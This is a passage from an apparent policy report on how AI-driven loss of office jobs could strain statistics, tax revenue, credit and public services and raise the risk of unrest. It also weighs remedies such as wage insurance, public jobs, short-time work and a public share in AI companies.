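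Suppose someone knows 50 working people well enough to hear if they lose their jobs. If 5% of workers lose their jobs in an ordinary year, she will hear of two or three cases. If AI raises the rate to 8%, she will hear of about four. But if the losses are independent of one another, about one person in four would hear of four or more even in an ordinary year, so hardly anyone could be sure that something had changed. If the rate reached 20%, she would hear of about ten, which would almost never happen in an ordinary year.

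Without honest statistics, people could easily miss a moderate rise in job losses, but not a very large one. A hiring freeze is even harder to notice because nobody is dismissed. Office work is now shrinking mainly through such freezes, so the figures matter most at this early stage, when interfering with them would also be most effective.

From 2007, Argentina's government reported inflation of around 10% a year, while independent estimates were above 20%, and it fined economists who published their own figures. The economist Alberto Cavallo and his colleagues found that people still used the official rate but mentally corrected for its bias. Shoppers could compare that rate with the prices they saw every day. Most people have no similar way to check employment figures, so a false one might go unnoticed for longer.

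### Steering the blame

Seeing a colleague leave doesn't tell you why she left. AI, high interest rates, overhiring and a manager's wish to please investors may all have contributed, and an outsider can't see how much each mattered. People who want to influence who gets blamed can therefore pick one true cause and leave out the rest. The table lists some explanations that would suit different groups.

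| Who gives the explanation | What they could blame | Why it would suit them |
|---|---|---|
| A company with falling sales | AI | The cuts look like progress |
| An AI developer | Interest rates and overhiring | There is less demand to regulate its products |
| A government that promotes AI | Graduates' expectations or foreign rivals | Its own policy escapes criticism |
| An anti-immigration party | Immigrants | Its supporters already agree |

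Influence over who gets blamed for job losses is harder to expose than a false statistic. It could also matter more for social conflict, because whom workers blame affects whether office and manual workers unite or turn on one another. European workers who lost out to robots moved towards nationalist parties even though no one had concealed the use of robots from them.

Better data could rule out some of the explanations. If interest rates fell and companies still didn't hire juniors, it would be harder to blame interest rates. If hiring recovered at firms that use little AI but not at similar firms that use a lot, overhiring would look like a weak explanation. Researchers can make these comparisons only if employers, payroll companies and AI developers let them see their records.

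## Could tax revenue, credit and public services fail?

Rich countries raise much of their revenue by taxing pay, so the loss of office salaries would strain their budgets. A lasting shortfall is much more likely than a collapse. The size of the shortfall depends mainly on who receives the money that employers stop paying to staff. The government gets back about half of the lost tax if that money becomes taxable profit at home, but may get back almost nothing if it goes to AI companies abroad. A credit crisis would be more dangerous than a shortfall, because it could turn gradual job losses into sudden ones.

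### Who pays the taxes

Individual income taxes and payroll taxes supplied 84% of American federal revenue in 2024, according to the RAND Corporation report *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor* (Price and Suresh, 2026). York and Kraschel, in *Summary of the Latest Federal Income Tax Data, Tax Year 2023*, report that the top tenth of taxpayers, with incomes above about $188,000, paid 70.5% of the income tax, while the bottom half paid 3.3%. The top 1% paid 38.4%, but much of their income comes from investments and businesses, which AI might make more profitable. The tax paid by the professionals just below them, about 32% of the total, is more at risk.

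If the income of Kinder's professional fell from $250,000 to $50,000, her income tax would fall by 95%, from $35,500 to about $1,850, at the average rates for those income bands (14.2% and 3.7%). The actual drop would be a little smaller, because $50,000 is near the top of its band, where people usually pay more than the band's average rate.

Governments also tax pay more heavily than profits. The top American rate is 37% on pay and 21% on company profits (Axios, *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*, 2026). Those rates overstate the gap, since few people pay 37% on most of their income and shareholders pay tax again on dividends. Price and Suresh still estimate that corporate rates would have to roughly double to match the tax on labour. In the European Union, governments collect about 37.0% of pay and 19.6% of capital income.

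### How much growth would replace the lost tax?

Suppose national income is 100, divided as it was in the EU in 2023, with 51.9 going to workers and 48.1 to owners of capital. At the European rates, the government collects 19.2 from pay and 9.4 from capital, or 28.6 in all. Suppose also that office workers earn half of all pay, close to the 46% of American wages that Dingel and Neiman attributed to jobs people can do from home.

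| Office pay that becomes profit | Revenue lost | Growth needed to replace it | Revenue lost if the profit escapes tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.6% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| 20% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 6.7% |
| 50% | 7.9% | 8.6% | 16.8% |
| All | 15.8% | 18.7% | 33.5% |

The growth column assumes that workers and owners share the extra income in the new proportions. If owners received all of it, replacing the loss in the second row would take growth of 4.6%. The calculation leaves out consumption taxes and benefits for people who lose their jobs.

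AI could well bring that much growth. Iselin and Nunn (2026), in *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*, project that rapid AI growth could raise federal revenue by as much as $216 billion, or 3.3%, by 2030, though the gain would be smaller if income shifts towards capital. World Commerce Review's *How the rise of AI matters for fiscal policy* explains that greater inequality can also raise federal revenue, because people at the top pay higher tax rates. ITIF (2026), a think tank that wants AI to spread quickly, expects most displaced workers to find other jobs. In its model, revenue falls only if the labour share drops sharply for many years.

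Price and Suresh are less optimistic about the transition. They find that if AI displaced a tenth of the workforce, the shock to federal revenue would resemble that of a recession, even if those workers later found jobs with similar pay. They add that cheap AI could be worse for the budget than expensive AI. If competition pushes the price of AI services down to their cost, there is little profit to tax, and falling prices reduce the dollar value of everything else the government taxes. Jones's best case for workers, in which AI makes office services almost free, could therefore make it harder to raise tax revenue.

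### Why growth may not pay for public services

Even if growth restores the lost revenue, public services may also cost more. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models this for the EU. It divides the economy into a market sector, which sells what it makes, and a tax-funded public-service sector, which includes administration, defence, schools and hospitals. Machines do about 54% of the tasks in the market sector but only 22% in public services.

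In their main scenario, machines take over another 5% of market tasks and 2.5% of public-service tasks, initially cutting the cost of each task by 20%. Market firms become more productive and compete for workers, so wages rise by 2.8%. Schools and hospitals have to match those wages, and staff account for most of their costs. Each lesson or operation therefore becomes 1.5% more expensive relative to market goods, even though machines do more of the work. This is another case of Baumol's cost disease.

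The deficit, measured as a share of the economy, then changes as follows:

change in deficit = 1.196 × change in public services' share of the economy + 0.174 × fall in the labour share

The 0.174 is the gap between the tax rates on labour and capital. The first number is more than 1 because the government also loses consumption tax when spending moves from private goods to public services.

If the government provides all the extra services people want, the deficit rises by 0.87 points even though the economy grows by 12%. Most of that rise comes from a fall of about 4.5 points in the labour share, which reduces revenue by 0.79 points. The higher cost of services adds less than 0.1 points to the deficit. If the government freezes services at their present level, their share of the economy shrinks by about two points and the deficit falls by 1.54 points. People would then buy 17% more private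 goods but get no more teaching or medical care. Services could grow by 7.3% without raising the deficit, but people would want them to grow by 11.3%.

The table shows how the change in the deficit, in percentage points, depends on other assumptions.

| Assumption | Services grow with demand | Services stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | +0.87 | −1.54 |
| No new capital, so wages fall by 9% to 10% | +0.47 | −0.34 |
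| Foreigners own the new capital and pay tax at home | +2.9 | +2.9 |
| Foreigners own it and pay tax where the capital is | +0.8 | +0.2 |

Automating public services faster doesn't stop the deficit from rising if services keep growing with demand. The deficit rises by 0.92 points when public services automate as fast as the market sector, and by 0.83 points when they don't automate at all. The government spends the savings on more services, while more of the country's income goes to lightly taxed capital.

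An increase of 0.87 points is serious but manageable. It is about two-thirds of the extra cost that the European Commission expects from an ageing population between 2022 and 2070. Governments could offset it by letting pensions and other cash benefits rise only with prices or wages, which would shrink them by 1.5 to 2 points as a share of the economy. But the model assumes that everyone who wants a job has one. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that unemployment would reduce tax receipts and increase spending on benefits, so their figures probably understate the pressure on public finances.

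### The Citrini scenario

The essay behind the market panic of February 2026 describes a much faster failure. Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) takes the form of a memo from June 2028, and its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Its imagined crisis develops in five steps:

1. Companies replace office workers with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI.
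2. Displaced professionals spend less, and many take service jobs, which lowers pay there.
3. Companies that sell to consumers lose business and replace more of their own staff.
4. Software companies default on loans from investment funds, and the losses spread to life insurers.
5. Professionals struggle to pay their mortgages, house prices fall and lenders become cautious.

By the end, unemployment is 10.2%, American shares have fallen 38% from their peak and federal revenue is 12% below official projections.

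Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's market dip might be the first partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. Linas, in *The 2035 Global Intelligence Crisis*, reports that IBM's shares fell by nearly 13% and those of the investment firm KKR by 9%, though both falls may have had other causes.

*Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises a rebuttal published by the trading firm Citadel Securities and written by its strategist Frank Flight. Flight noted that job advertisements for software engineers were up 11% on the year before. He argued that new technologies usually spread slowly at first, and that replacing office workers on this scale would take far more computing power than companies now use. The extra demand would raise the price of computing until people were cheaper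 for some tasks.

He also challenges the idea of "ghost GDP", Citrini's term for output that never reaches ordinary consumers. In one of the essay's examples, a company cuts its spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million, saving $15 million overall. Citrini stresses the lost wages. Flight replies that the savings become profits or lower prices, and that someone then spends them, invests them or pays them in tax.

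Flight is right that the money doesn't vanish, so total demand would probably fall much less than Citrini imagines. But shareholders tend to save more of an extra dollar than employees do, and profits that companies invest in data centres aren't spent in restaurants. So some businesses could lose most of their customers while the economy kept growing.

Another critic, Linas, calculates that the scenario requires change ten to twelve times as fast as any historical precedent. Citrini counts half of American workers as white-collar, but the Burning Glass Institute counts about a fifth of the labour force. The economist Robert Allen offered a slower alternative. He told the *Financial Times* that he thinks Britain and America have been in another Engels' pause since the early 1970s, with wages lagging behind growth. Today's low unemployment doesn't refute Citrini's scenario, in which the recession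 begins in 2027, but none of the evidence on hiring so far suggests a spiral.

### Mortgages, spending and banks

The mortgage part of the scenario deserves more attention than its dates. Americans owe about $13 trillion on their homes, and lenders assume that a borrower with a good salary will keep earning about as much for up to thirty years. Citrini describes a product manager who goes from $180,000 a year to $45,000 as an Uber driver. A mortgage payment of $4,000 a month would have taken 27% of her old pay but would exceed her entire new income. Her loan would have been sound when the bank made it, unlike many loans in 2008, which the borrowers could never have afforded.

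Such a borrower can usually avoid default for a while by using savings, relying on a partner's income or selling the house. Selling gets harder if her neighbours work in the same industry and are selling too. Meanwhile she stops eating out and puts off repairs. By Citrini's figures, the top tenth of earners do more than half of all consumer spending, so a 2% fall in office employment could cut non-essential spending by 3% to 4%.

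Banks can make such losses worse. Suppose a bank has $8 of its own money behind every $100 of loans. If borrowers fail to repay $4, the bank loses half of that $8. To restore the old ratio without raising new money, it would have to cut its remaining loans from $96 to $50. Builders and shops that never used AI would then lose credit and dismiss staff. Real banks can raise money or stop paying dividends, and since 2008 regulators have made them fund more of their lending with their own money.

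Investment funds are less exposed to panic because their investors can't withdraw for years. Citrini sees the life insurers that have bought the funds' loans as the weak point. If regulators judged those loans riskier, insurers might have to sell them at a bad time.

Office work is now shrinking through reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which makes a mortgage crisis less likely. Young people who can't find a first job generally have no mortgage to default on, so a long hiring freeze would weaken demand for homes without causing a wave of missed payments. A recession, even one that automation didn't cause, could change that by compressing years of job losses into months. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that up to 90% of job losses from automation occur in the first year of a recession.

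Lenders could lose money on loans to AI companies as well as on loans to borrowers whom AI replaces. In Chicago Booth's article, Rajan asks how AI companies will repay their huge and growing debts if governments limit the profits of any company that comes close to a monopoly. Stiff competition could also leave AI companies without enough money to repay what they owe.

### Do spending cuts cause unrest?

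A government with a shortfall can borrow, raise taxes or cut spending, and cuts seem the most likely to cause unrest. Ponticelli and Voth's *Austerity and anarchy* studies 24 European countries from 1919 to 2008, using a database of riots, demonstrations, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions compiled from *New York Times* reports. The average country had fewer than 1.4 incidents a year when spending rose or cuts were moderate, 2.7 when cuts exceeded 3% of GDP, and about four when they reached 5%. Tax rises made little difference to the number of incidents.

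These averages don't prove that cuts cause unrest, since a recession can produce both. When Ponticelli and Voth controlled for economic growth and other conditions, an additional cut of 2.5% of GDP was associated with only 0.16 more incidents a year per 10 million people. The link also held in the data from after 1970, where they could also control for changes in unemployment.

To better isolate the effect of spending cuts on unrest, Ponticelli and Voth used the fact that governments tend to copy their neighbours. If nearby countries cut spending one year, a government was more likely to cut its own the next, regardless of public mood at home. They left out neighbours that had unrest of their own, because protest can spread across borders. By this method, the same cut led to 1.7 more incidents, about ten times the earlier estimate.

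One possible explanation is that the simple comparison underestimates the effect because governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble. That is plausible, but a tenfold difference calls for caution. Neighbouring countries also share problems, such as a banking crisis, that can both anger people and force cuts. The evidence that cuts provoke unrest is fairly good, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

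Most of the extra incidents were riots, demonstrations and strikes rather than attempts to overthrow the state. The link between cuts and unrest appeared mainly in full democracies, where people can protest more safely. In the first draft of the study, Ponticelli and Voth (2011) also found that governments quickly reversed cuts that had led to unrest. When a government restores a hospital's budget after a protest, it is a sign that institutions are responding, but the deficit remains as large as before.

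The shortfalls in this section are smaller than the spending cuts that coincided with the most unrest. Closing Bastani and colleagues' gap entirely through spending cuts would require cuts of less than 1% of GDP. Federal revenue is roughly 17% of American GDP, so even Citrini's 12% revenue loss would equal about 2% of GDP, before any extra spending on the unemployed.

### What keeps a strained state working

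A government's main protection is time, which it gains by borrowing. The United States borrows in a currency it can create, so it doesn't have to default or close a budget gap in a single year. That freedom is limited, because creating too much money causes inflation and US debt is already high. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here* warns that the debt would keep rising even if AI produced strong economic growth.

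States and cities have much less time. Nearly every American state must balance its budget, so a state that depends on income tax from well-paid professionals might have to cut funding for schools and universities within a year. When Detroit went bankrupt in 2013, after decades of losing factories and residents, about 40% of its streetlights didn't work. Michigan and the federal government kept functioning, and the city recovered some of its services. If services fail during the interim period, they will probably fail in particular places first.

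Taxing spending as well as income also helps protect revenue, because displaced workers pay less income tax but still pay tax on what they buy. European governments rely on taxes on spending more than the US federal government does. Programmes that keep workers with their employers can slow a downturn. AI Frontiers credits Germany's short-time work scheme, which replaces part of the pay of workers on reduced hours, with helping Germany become the only G7 country to avoid rising unemployment in the 2008 crisis. The scheme would do less for workers whose jobs AI has taken permanently, because it suits temporary slumps.

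### Countries that buy their AI

A country that imports its AI can lose the tax on wages without gaining the tax on profits. Suppose a European insurer replaces a clerk who earns €40,000 a year with software from an American company. At the EU's average rates, the government loses €14,800 a year in tax on her pay. If the software costs €4,000 a year, the insurer's profit rises by €36,000 and the government gets back about €7,100. If the software costs €36,000, the government gets back only about €800, and most of the former salary leaves the country.

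Importing countries therefore benefit especially from competition between AI companies. Rajan thinks this competition is more likely than domination by a few companies. Who owns the new capital matters for the same reason. In Bastani and colleagues' model, if foreigners own it and pay tax only in their own countries, the government loses tax on profits. It also loses consumption tax, because the income leaves before residents can spend it.

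Countries with large AI companies may not collect much tax either. Price and Suresh warn that companies can avoid tax by moving patents and software rights to foreign subsidiaries. Brookings' *Future tax policy* describes a possible later stage in which AI companies reinvest nearly everything they earn in data centres and power plants, leaving little taxable profit anywhere.

Countries that sell office work abroad could suffer most. India exports more than $200 billion of computer services a year, which helps pay for its imports. In Citrini's scenario, Western clients switch to AI, the rupee falls by 18% in four months and India begins talks with the International Monetary Fund. India's currency reserves and domestic economy are large, so that outcome is far from certain. A smaller country that depended on call centres and owed its debts in dollars would be more vulnerable, because its export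 income would shrink while a weaker currency made those debts more expensive to repay.

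## Which measures lower the risk of conflict?

Reliable incomes and available work have the best record of reducing unrest. Supporting people is harder in the interim period, because society must help displaced office workers without tempting cleaners, nurses and builders to stop working. Another difficulty is that most existing programmes help people who have lost a job, while AI has so far mainly kept young people from getting one.

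### The universal payment dilemma

Kinder objects that large universal payments would draw people away from essential work and that small ones would leave a displaced consultant angry.

Cost alone rules out the large payment. The United States has about 270 million adults, and paying each of them the $200,000 a year that Kinder's professional loses would cost $54 trillion annually, far more than the American economy produces. A payment of $1,000 a month would cost a little over $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of GDP and roughly three fifths of federal revenue.

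Most people would probably keep working if they received $1,000 a month. In a trial in Texas and Illinois, the economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues gave 1,000 people on low incomes that amount for three years, and gave a comparison group $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the comparison group and earned $1,500 to $2,000 a year less. Alaska pays every resident a share of its oil fund, usually $1,000 to $2,000 a year. Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu found no fall in employment there, although part-time work rose by about 1.8 percentage points. Residents may have created some jobs by spending the money locally.

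Less reassuringly, Mikhail Golosov and his colleagues estimated that American lottery winners' households earned about 50 cents less for each extra dollar of yearly income. At that rate, a payment of $12,000 a year would reduce a household's earnings by about $6,000. Nobody has tested a permanent payment of that size across a whole country. If it led hospital cleaners to work even 4% fewer hours, hospitals would have to raise pay to get those hours back, which would benefit cleaners but increase hospitals' costs.

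A modest payment can be useful without replacing a whole salary. Kinder is right about the consultant, who would recover only 6% of the lost income. But a clerk whose pay fell from $45,000 to $33,000 would recover the full $12,000. If McKinsey is right that most declining jobs are low-paid, many more people will be in the clerk's position than in the consultant's.

Bruenig (2026) argues in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state* that societies already know how to support people who don't work, such as children and pensioners, and that more productive technology makes this easier. But the United States has a weak starting point. Kinder notes that unemployment benefits there run out after six months and don't cover every worker.

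### Insuring wages and sharing hours

Wage insurance avoids the first half of Kinder's dilemma because it pays only people who have taken a new job at lower pay. An American programme offered it to workers aged 50 and over who had lost jobs to foreign trade and whose new jobs paid no more than $50,000. It paid half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. AI Frontiers reports that the programme raised the probability of employment by an estimated 8% to 17% and largely paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on benefits. The wider trade programme it belonged to closed to new groups of workers in 2022.

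The table compares what three people would get, ignoring tax and the age limit.

| Measure | Consultant, from $250,000 to $50,000 | Clerk, from $45,000 to $33,000 | Graduate never hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 a year for everyone | 6% of the loss | All of the loss | $12,000 a year |
| The trade programme's wage insurance, over two years | 2.5% | 42% | Nothing |
| Half the lost pay, with no maximum | 50% | 50% | Nothing |

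Without a maximum payment, wage insurance would give the consultant $100,000 a year, nearly three times the pay of a care worker on $35,000 whose taxes helped to fund it. A maximum makes the scheme easier to defend, but it also means the scheme can't calm the best-paid workers. Wage insurance also encourages office workers to take manual jobs, which helps short-staffed employers but could lower pay for people already in those jobs.

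Officials in the trade programme had to certify that trade had caused the job losses. AI's part in a layoff is much harder to prove, so it would be simpler to insure everyone who takes a large pay cut after losing a job. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan (2026) estimates the cost of one insurance plan for workers whom AI displaces.

Short-time work protects jobs before they disappear. If a German insurer has 100 staff but enough work for only 80, it can cut everyone's hours by a fifth instead of dismissing 20 people. The German scheme, known as Kurzarbeit, replaces at least 60% of the take-home pay they lose, so each worker gives up about 8% of her income. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that a similar Italian scheme saved many jobs during the 2008 crisis, but that the effect vanished when the subsidies ended. The scheme also kept workers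 in weak firms when stronger ones could have hired them. Such schemes are therefore most useful for stopping a recession from speeding up automation.

### Retraining for the trades

The evidence on retraining displaced workers is mixed. Kinder calls it one of the worst-performing kinds of help, but some studies have found gains. Benjamin Hyman compared similar American workers whose applications for trade aid went to stricter or more lenient officials. Those who got the aid, which included training, earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, though their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Lawrence Katz and his colleagues reviewed trials of programmes that train low-paid people for industries with known vacancies, and found that earnings rose by roughly 12% to 34%. These programmes screened applicants carefully and helped them find jobs, so the results may not apply to a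 50-year-old lawyer.

The trades also lack teachers. The United States has about 800,000 electricians. If one in four of them took on an apprentice for four years, 50,000 people would qualify each year. At that rate, it would take 30 years to train one person for each missing office job. Faster training would crowd the trades and lower pay, so retraining can help some displaced workers but not most of them.

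### Sperling's case for full employment

Gene Sperling, who directed the National Economic Council under Presidents Clinton and Obama, wants governments to create jobs rather than pay people to live without them. In *On AI*, Sperling (2026) argues that supporters of universal payments and AI dividends undervalue the purpose and company people find in work, ignore how full employment raises wages and strengthens workers' bargaining position, and overlook how much useful work nobody is paying for. He adds that the payments would use up money that could create jobs.

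Sperling's examples in *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* come mostly from care and education. He reports that 8 million American pupils attend schools without a counsellor. Between 8 and 16 million people have disabilities such as autism or cerebral palsy, but only about 1.5 million skilled workers support them. He suggests funding up to 20 million such jobs at $75,000 each. Funding all 20 million would cost $1.5 trillion a year, about half as much as paying every adult $1,000 a month.

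Two studies support his claim that work provides more than income. Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues randomly offered Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh either paid work or the same amount of cash. Work improved their mental health substantially more than cash did, and two thirds of those who had worked were willing to continue for a week without pay. In the Austrian town of Gramatneusiedl, Maximilian Kasy and Lukas Lehner found that a guaranteed job improved long-term unemployed people's incomes, social contacts and sense of purpose. Neither study involved well-paid professionals, who might resent being offered a public job far below their old one.

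Sperling's plan is also very large. Its 20 million jobs would employ about 12% of today's labour force, while the largest New Deal jobs programme employed about 3.3 million people, or some 6%, at its peak in 1938. Many disability support workers already leave within a year because the pay is low, so better-paid public jobs would draw staff away from private care homes unless those homes raised pay too. But teaching and counselling would suit graduates better than plumbing, and the programme could expand gradually.

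Public jobs could also reach people whom wage insurance misses. *The Solution to the AI Catch-22* (Sperling and Waldman, 2026) cites research by Census Bureau economists showing that graduates in the tenth of college subjects most exposed to AI became less likely to find a first job after ChatGPT's release. A year or two of paid public service would give them an income, experience and colleagues.

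### Slower automation or more equipment

Kording and Marinescu suggest investing in physical capital or slowing automation to prevent wages from eventually falling, as they do in their model. In the model's baseline, stopping when AI does half of intelligence tasks would keep wages about 21% higher than full automation would, but leave output about 20% lower. The economy would give up 0.85 units of output to preserve 0.15 units of wages. Letting automation continue and taxing its owners to compensate workers would therefore be much cheaper, if governments could collect the tax.

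Investing in physical capital avoids that loss of output, although someone has to pay for the equipment. Governments could fund housing, clinics and transport, or make them easier to build. Unlike investment in software, such projects would also employ manual workers immediately.

China is trying to delay AI selectively. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), the State Council's October guidelines give priority to AI in industries with labour shortages or dangerous work, and encourage companies to give workers notice before deploying AI on a large scale. This would reduce output less than slowing AI everywhere, but local officials who want growth may ignore the guidelines.

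### A public share in AI companies

If income shifts from workers to owners, governments can give everyone a share of ownership. AI Frontiers describes proposals for AI companies to transfer shares to a public fund, which would pay dividends or finance services. The payments would grow with profits and replace some of the tax revenue that governments lose on wages.

A public fund that owns shares in companies would pay people little at first. If it owned a tenth of companies worth $20 trillion in total and paid out 4% of its value each year, every American adult would get about $300 a year. At the same rate, paying everyone $12,000 a year would require a fund of $81 trillion, more than all listed American companies were worth in 2025. AI Frontiers cites the economists David Autor and Neil Thompson, who want experiments with public ownership to begin now because spreading ownership widely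 would take decades.

Supporters also hope that ownership will be harder to take away than a benefit. Alaska gives some reason to doubt this, because its governor cut the dividend roughly in half in 2016 when oil revenue fell. A government with a large holding in AI companies would also lose money whenever it restrained them, which could make it less willing to regulate them.

### Can employers dismiss people because of AI?

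Courts in China have set the clearest limits on replacing workers with AI. Zhou, the worker dismissed in the Hangzhou case, had checked the accuracy of answers from language models and refused a demotion that would have cut his pay by 40%. Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) reports that the court treated adopting AI as the company's own business choice, not an unforeseeable change that would justify ending his contract. In December 2025, officials in Beijing had highlighted a similar case, in which a mapping company dismissed a man after automating his data work.

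Zhou received more than 260,000 yuan (about $38,000), according to Jungco (2026), in *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings*. He had earned 25,000 yuan a month, so this was roughly ten months' pay. The ruling makes replacing workers with AI more expensive but doesn't prevent it, because a company whose AI costs almost nothing to run would recover the payment in saved wages within a year.

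Italian courts have ruled differently on dismissals involving AI, in cases with different circumstances. In November 2025 a court in Rome upheld the dismissal of a graphic designer after a restructuring in which a marketing team that also used AI took over the remaining work, according to MediaLaws' *AI-Driven Dismissal*. But Canella Camaiora's *Replaced by AI?*, from an Italian law firm, warns that AI was marginal to that judgment. In April 2026 a court in Genoa ordered an employer to take back one of four people whom AI had replaced, according to Sichirliiscaia's *Genoa*.

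American states have mostly chosen to require disclosure. From July 2027, California will require employers to say when AI or other automation causes a mass layoff. The law leaves the 60-day notice period and the penalties unchanged, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. Another California law forbids employers to let software fire people without human oversight, as Kobie (2026) reports in *California bans firing by 'robo boss'*. A human manager may still fire someone because software can do the job.

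Employers across the country publicly blamed AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026 (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job in layoffs*), but New York employers did not tick the automation box. This suggests that disclosure rules are easy to evade.

Stronger limits on dismissal might also discourage hiring. When American state courts made dismissal riskier for employers in the 1970s and 1980s, one of the new legal doctrines reduced employment by about 0.8% to 1.7%, according to David Autor, John Donohue and Stewart Schwab. Such limits protect existing staff but may make it harder for beginners, who are already doing worst, to find work. Longer notice periods and severance pay would give people time to adjust, with less risk of keeping them stuck in their current jobs.

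### What reduces unrest itself?

India provides some of the best evidence that guaranteed work can reduce violence. In three phases starting in 2006, the government gave each rural household the right to 100 days of paid work a year. Thiemo Fetzer found that before the guarantee, poor monsoons lowered farm incomes and led to more violence in areas with a Maoist insurgency. After the guarantee began, the link between poor monsoons and violence largely disappeared, because households could take more public work in bad years.

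The guarantee may have taken time to reduce violence in these areas. Gaurav Khanna and Laura Zimmermann found that violence rose at first in districts that received the guarantee, mainly because police attacked the rebels more. They suggest that villagers who trusted the government more gave the police more information. India's farm labourers were also much poorer than displaced office workers would be, so the main lesson is that aid should expand automatically when incomes fall.

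In rich democracies, aid to workers who lose their jobs can reduce voters' anger at the government. Yotam Margalit compared American counties in the 2004 presidential election and found that job losses from foreign competition reduced the vote for President Bush more than other job losses did. The effect was smaller where the government had approved more of the affected workers for training and income support. This suggests that people notice the aid, but the counties may have differed in other ways, and voting against a president is far from a breakdown of order.

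People also notice when government support stops. Fetzer found that British districts hit harder by welfare cuts after 2010 turned more strongly to UKIP, the party that campaigned to leave the European Union. This fits Ponticelli and Voth's finding that spending cuts tend to increase protest. A generous programme that expires after two years could therefore cause a backlash. The risk of conflict also depends on policing, since police who open fire can turn a protest into an uprising, as they did in Nepal.

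### Protecting statistics and journalism

Governments can't direct aid well if they don't know who is losing work. Parliaments could appoint chief statisticians for fixed terms and allow their dismissal only for misconduct. When statisticians change a definition, they could publish both the old and new series for several years. Doing this would have answered much of the criticism of China's youth unemployment rate.

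Leicht wants official agencies to collect more detailed data and AI companies to disclose how customers use their models to replace labour. He complained that Anthropic's published figures left out use by large businesses and use through its programming interface, so they understated how much AI replaces labour rather than assisting it.

Newsrooms need money that doesn't depend on pleasing officials or a single owner. In Besley and Prat's model, an outlet that earns little from its audience is cheap to silence. A public subsidy could help if it were allocated by a fixed formula, but a minister who could choose the recipients would have a new way to buy silence. Honest reporting may not reduce protest, and could even help people to organise, but it makes it harder for politicians to blame immigrants or graduates for losses that automation caused. It also lets governments learn of discontent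 while they can still address it with small concessions.

### The timing problem

Leicht expects a calm first phase, which would discredit people who had warned of mass displacement just when the measures they proposed were becoming most necessary. If politicians wait for proof, they may have to redesign taxes and welfare during a crisis.

He concludes that people who expect severe disruption should say from the start that a calm phase will probably come first, so that the calm doesn't discredit them. They should also agree in advance on what evidence would show that the next phase is beginning. Finally, he argues that they should support ordinary measures such as wage insurance now, because early hardship could help populists take over the debate and tie each party to a position it can't easily abandon.

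Laws with automatic triggers would put this into practice. Some American states already extend unemployment benefits when their unemployment rate passes 6.5%, but the national rate is 4.0%, so that trigger would miss a long hiring freeze. A better trigger would compare the hiring of young people in exposed occupations with hiring in other work, so that an ordinary recession didn't set it off. Politicians could pass such a law during the calm phase without agreeing on whose forecast is right, because payments would start only if the later disruption came.
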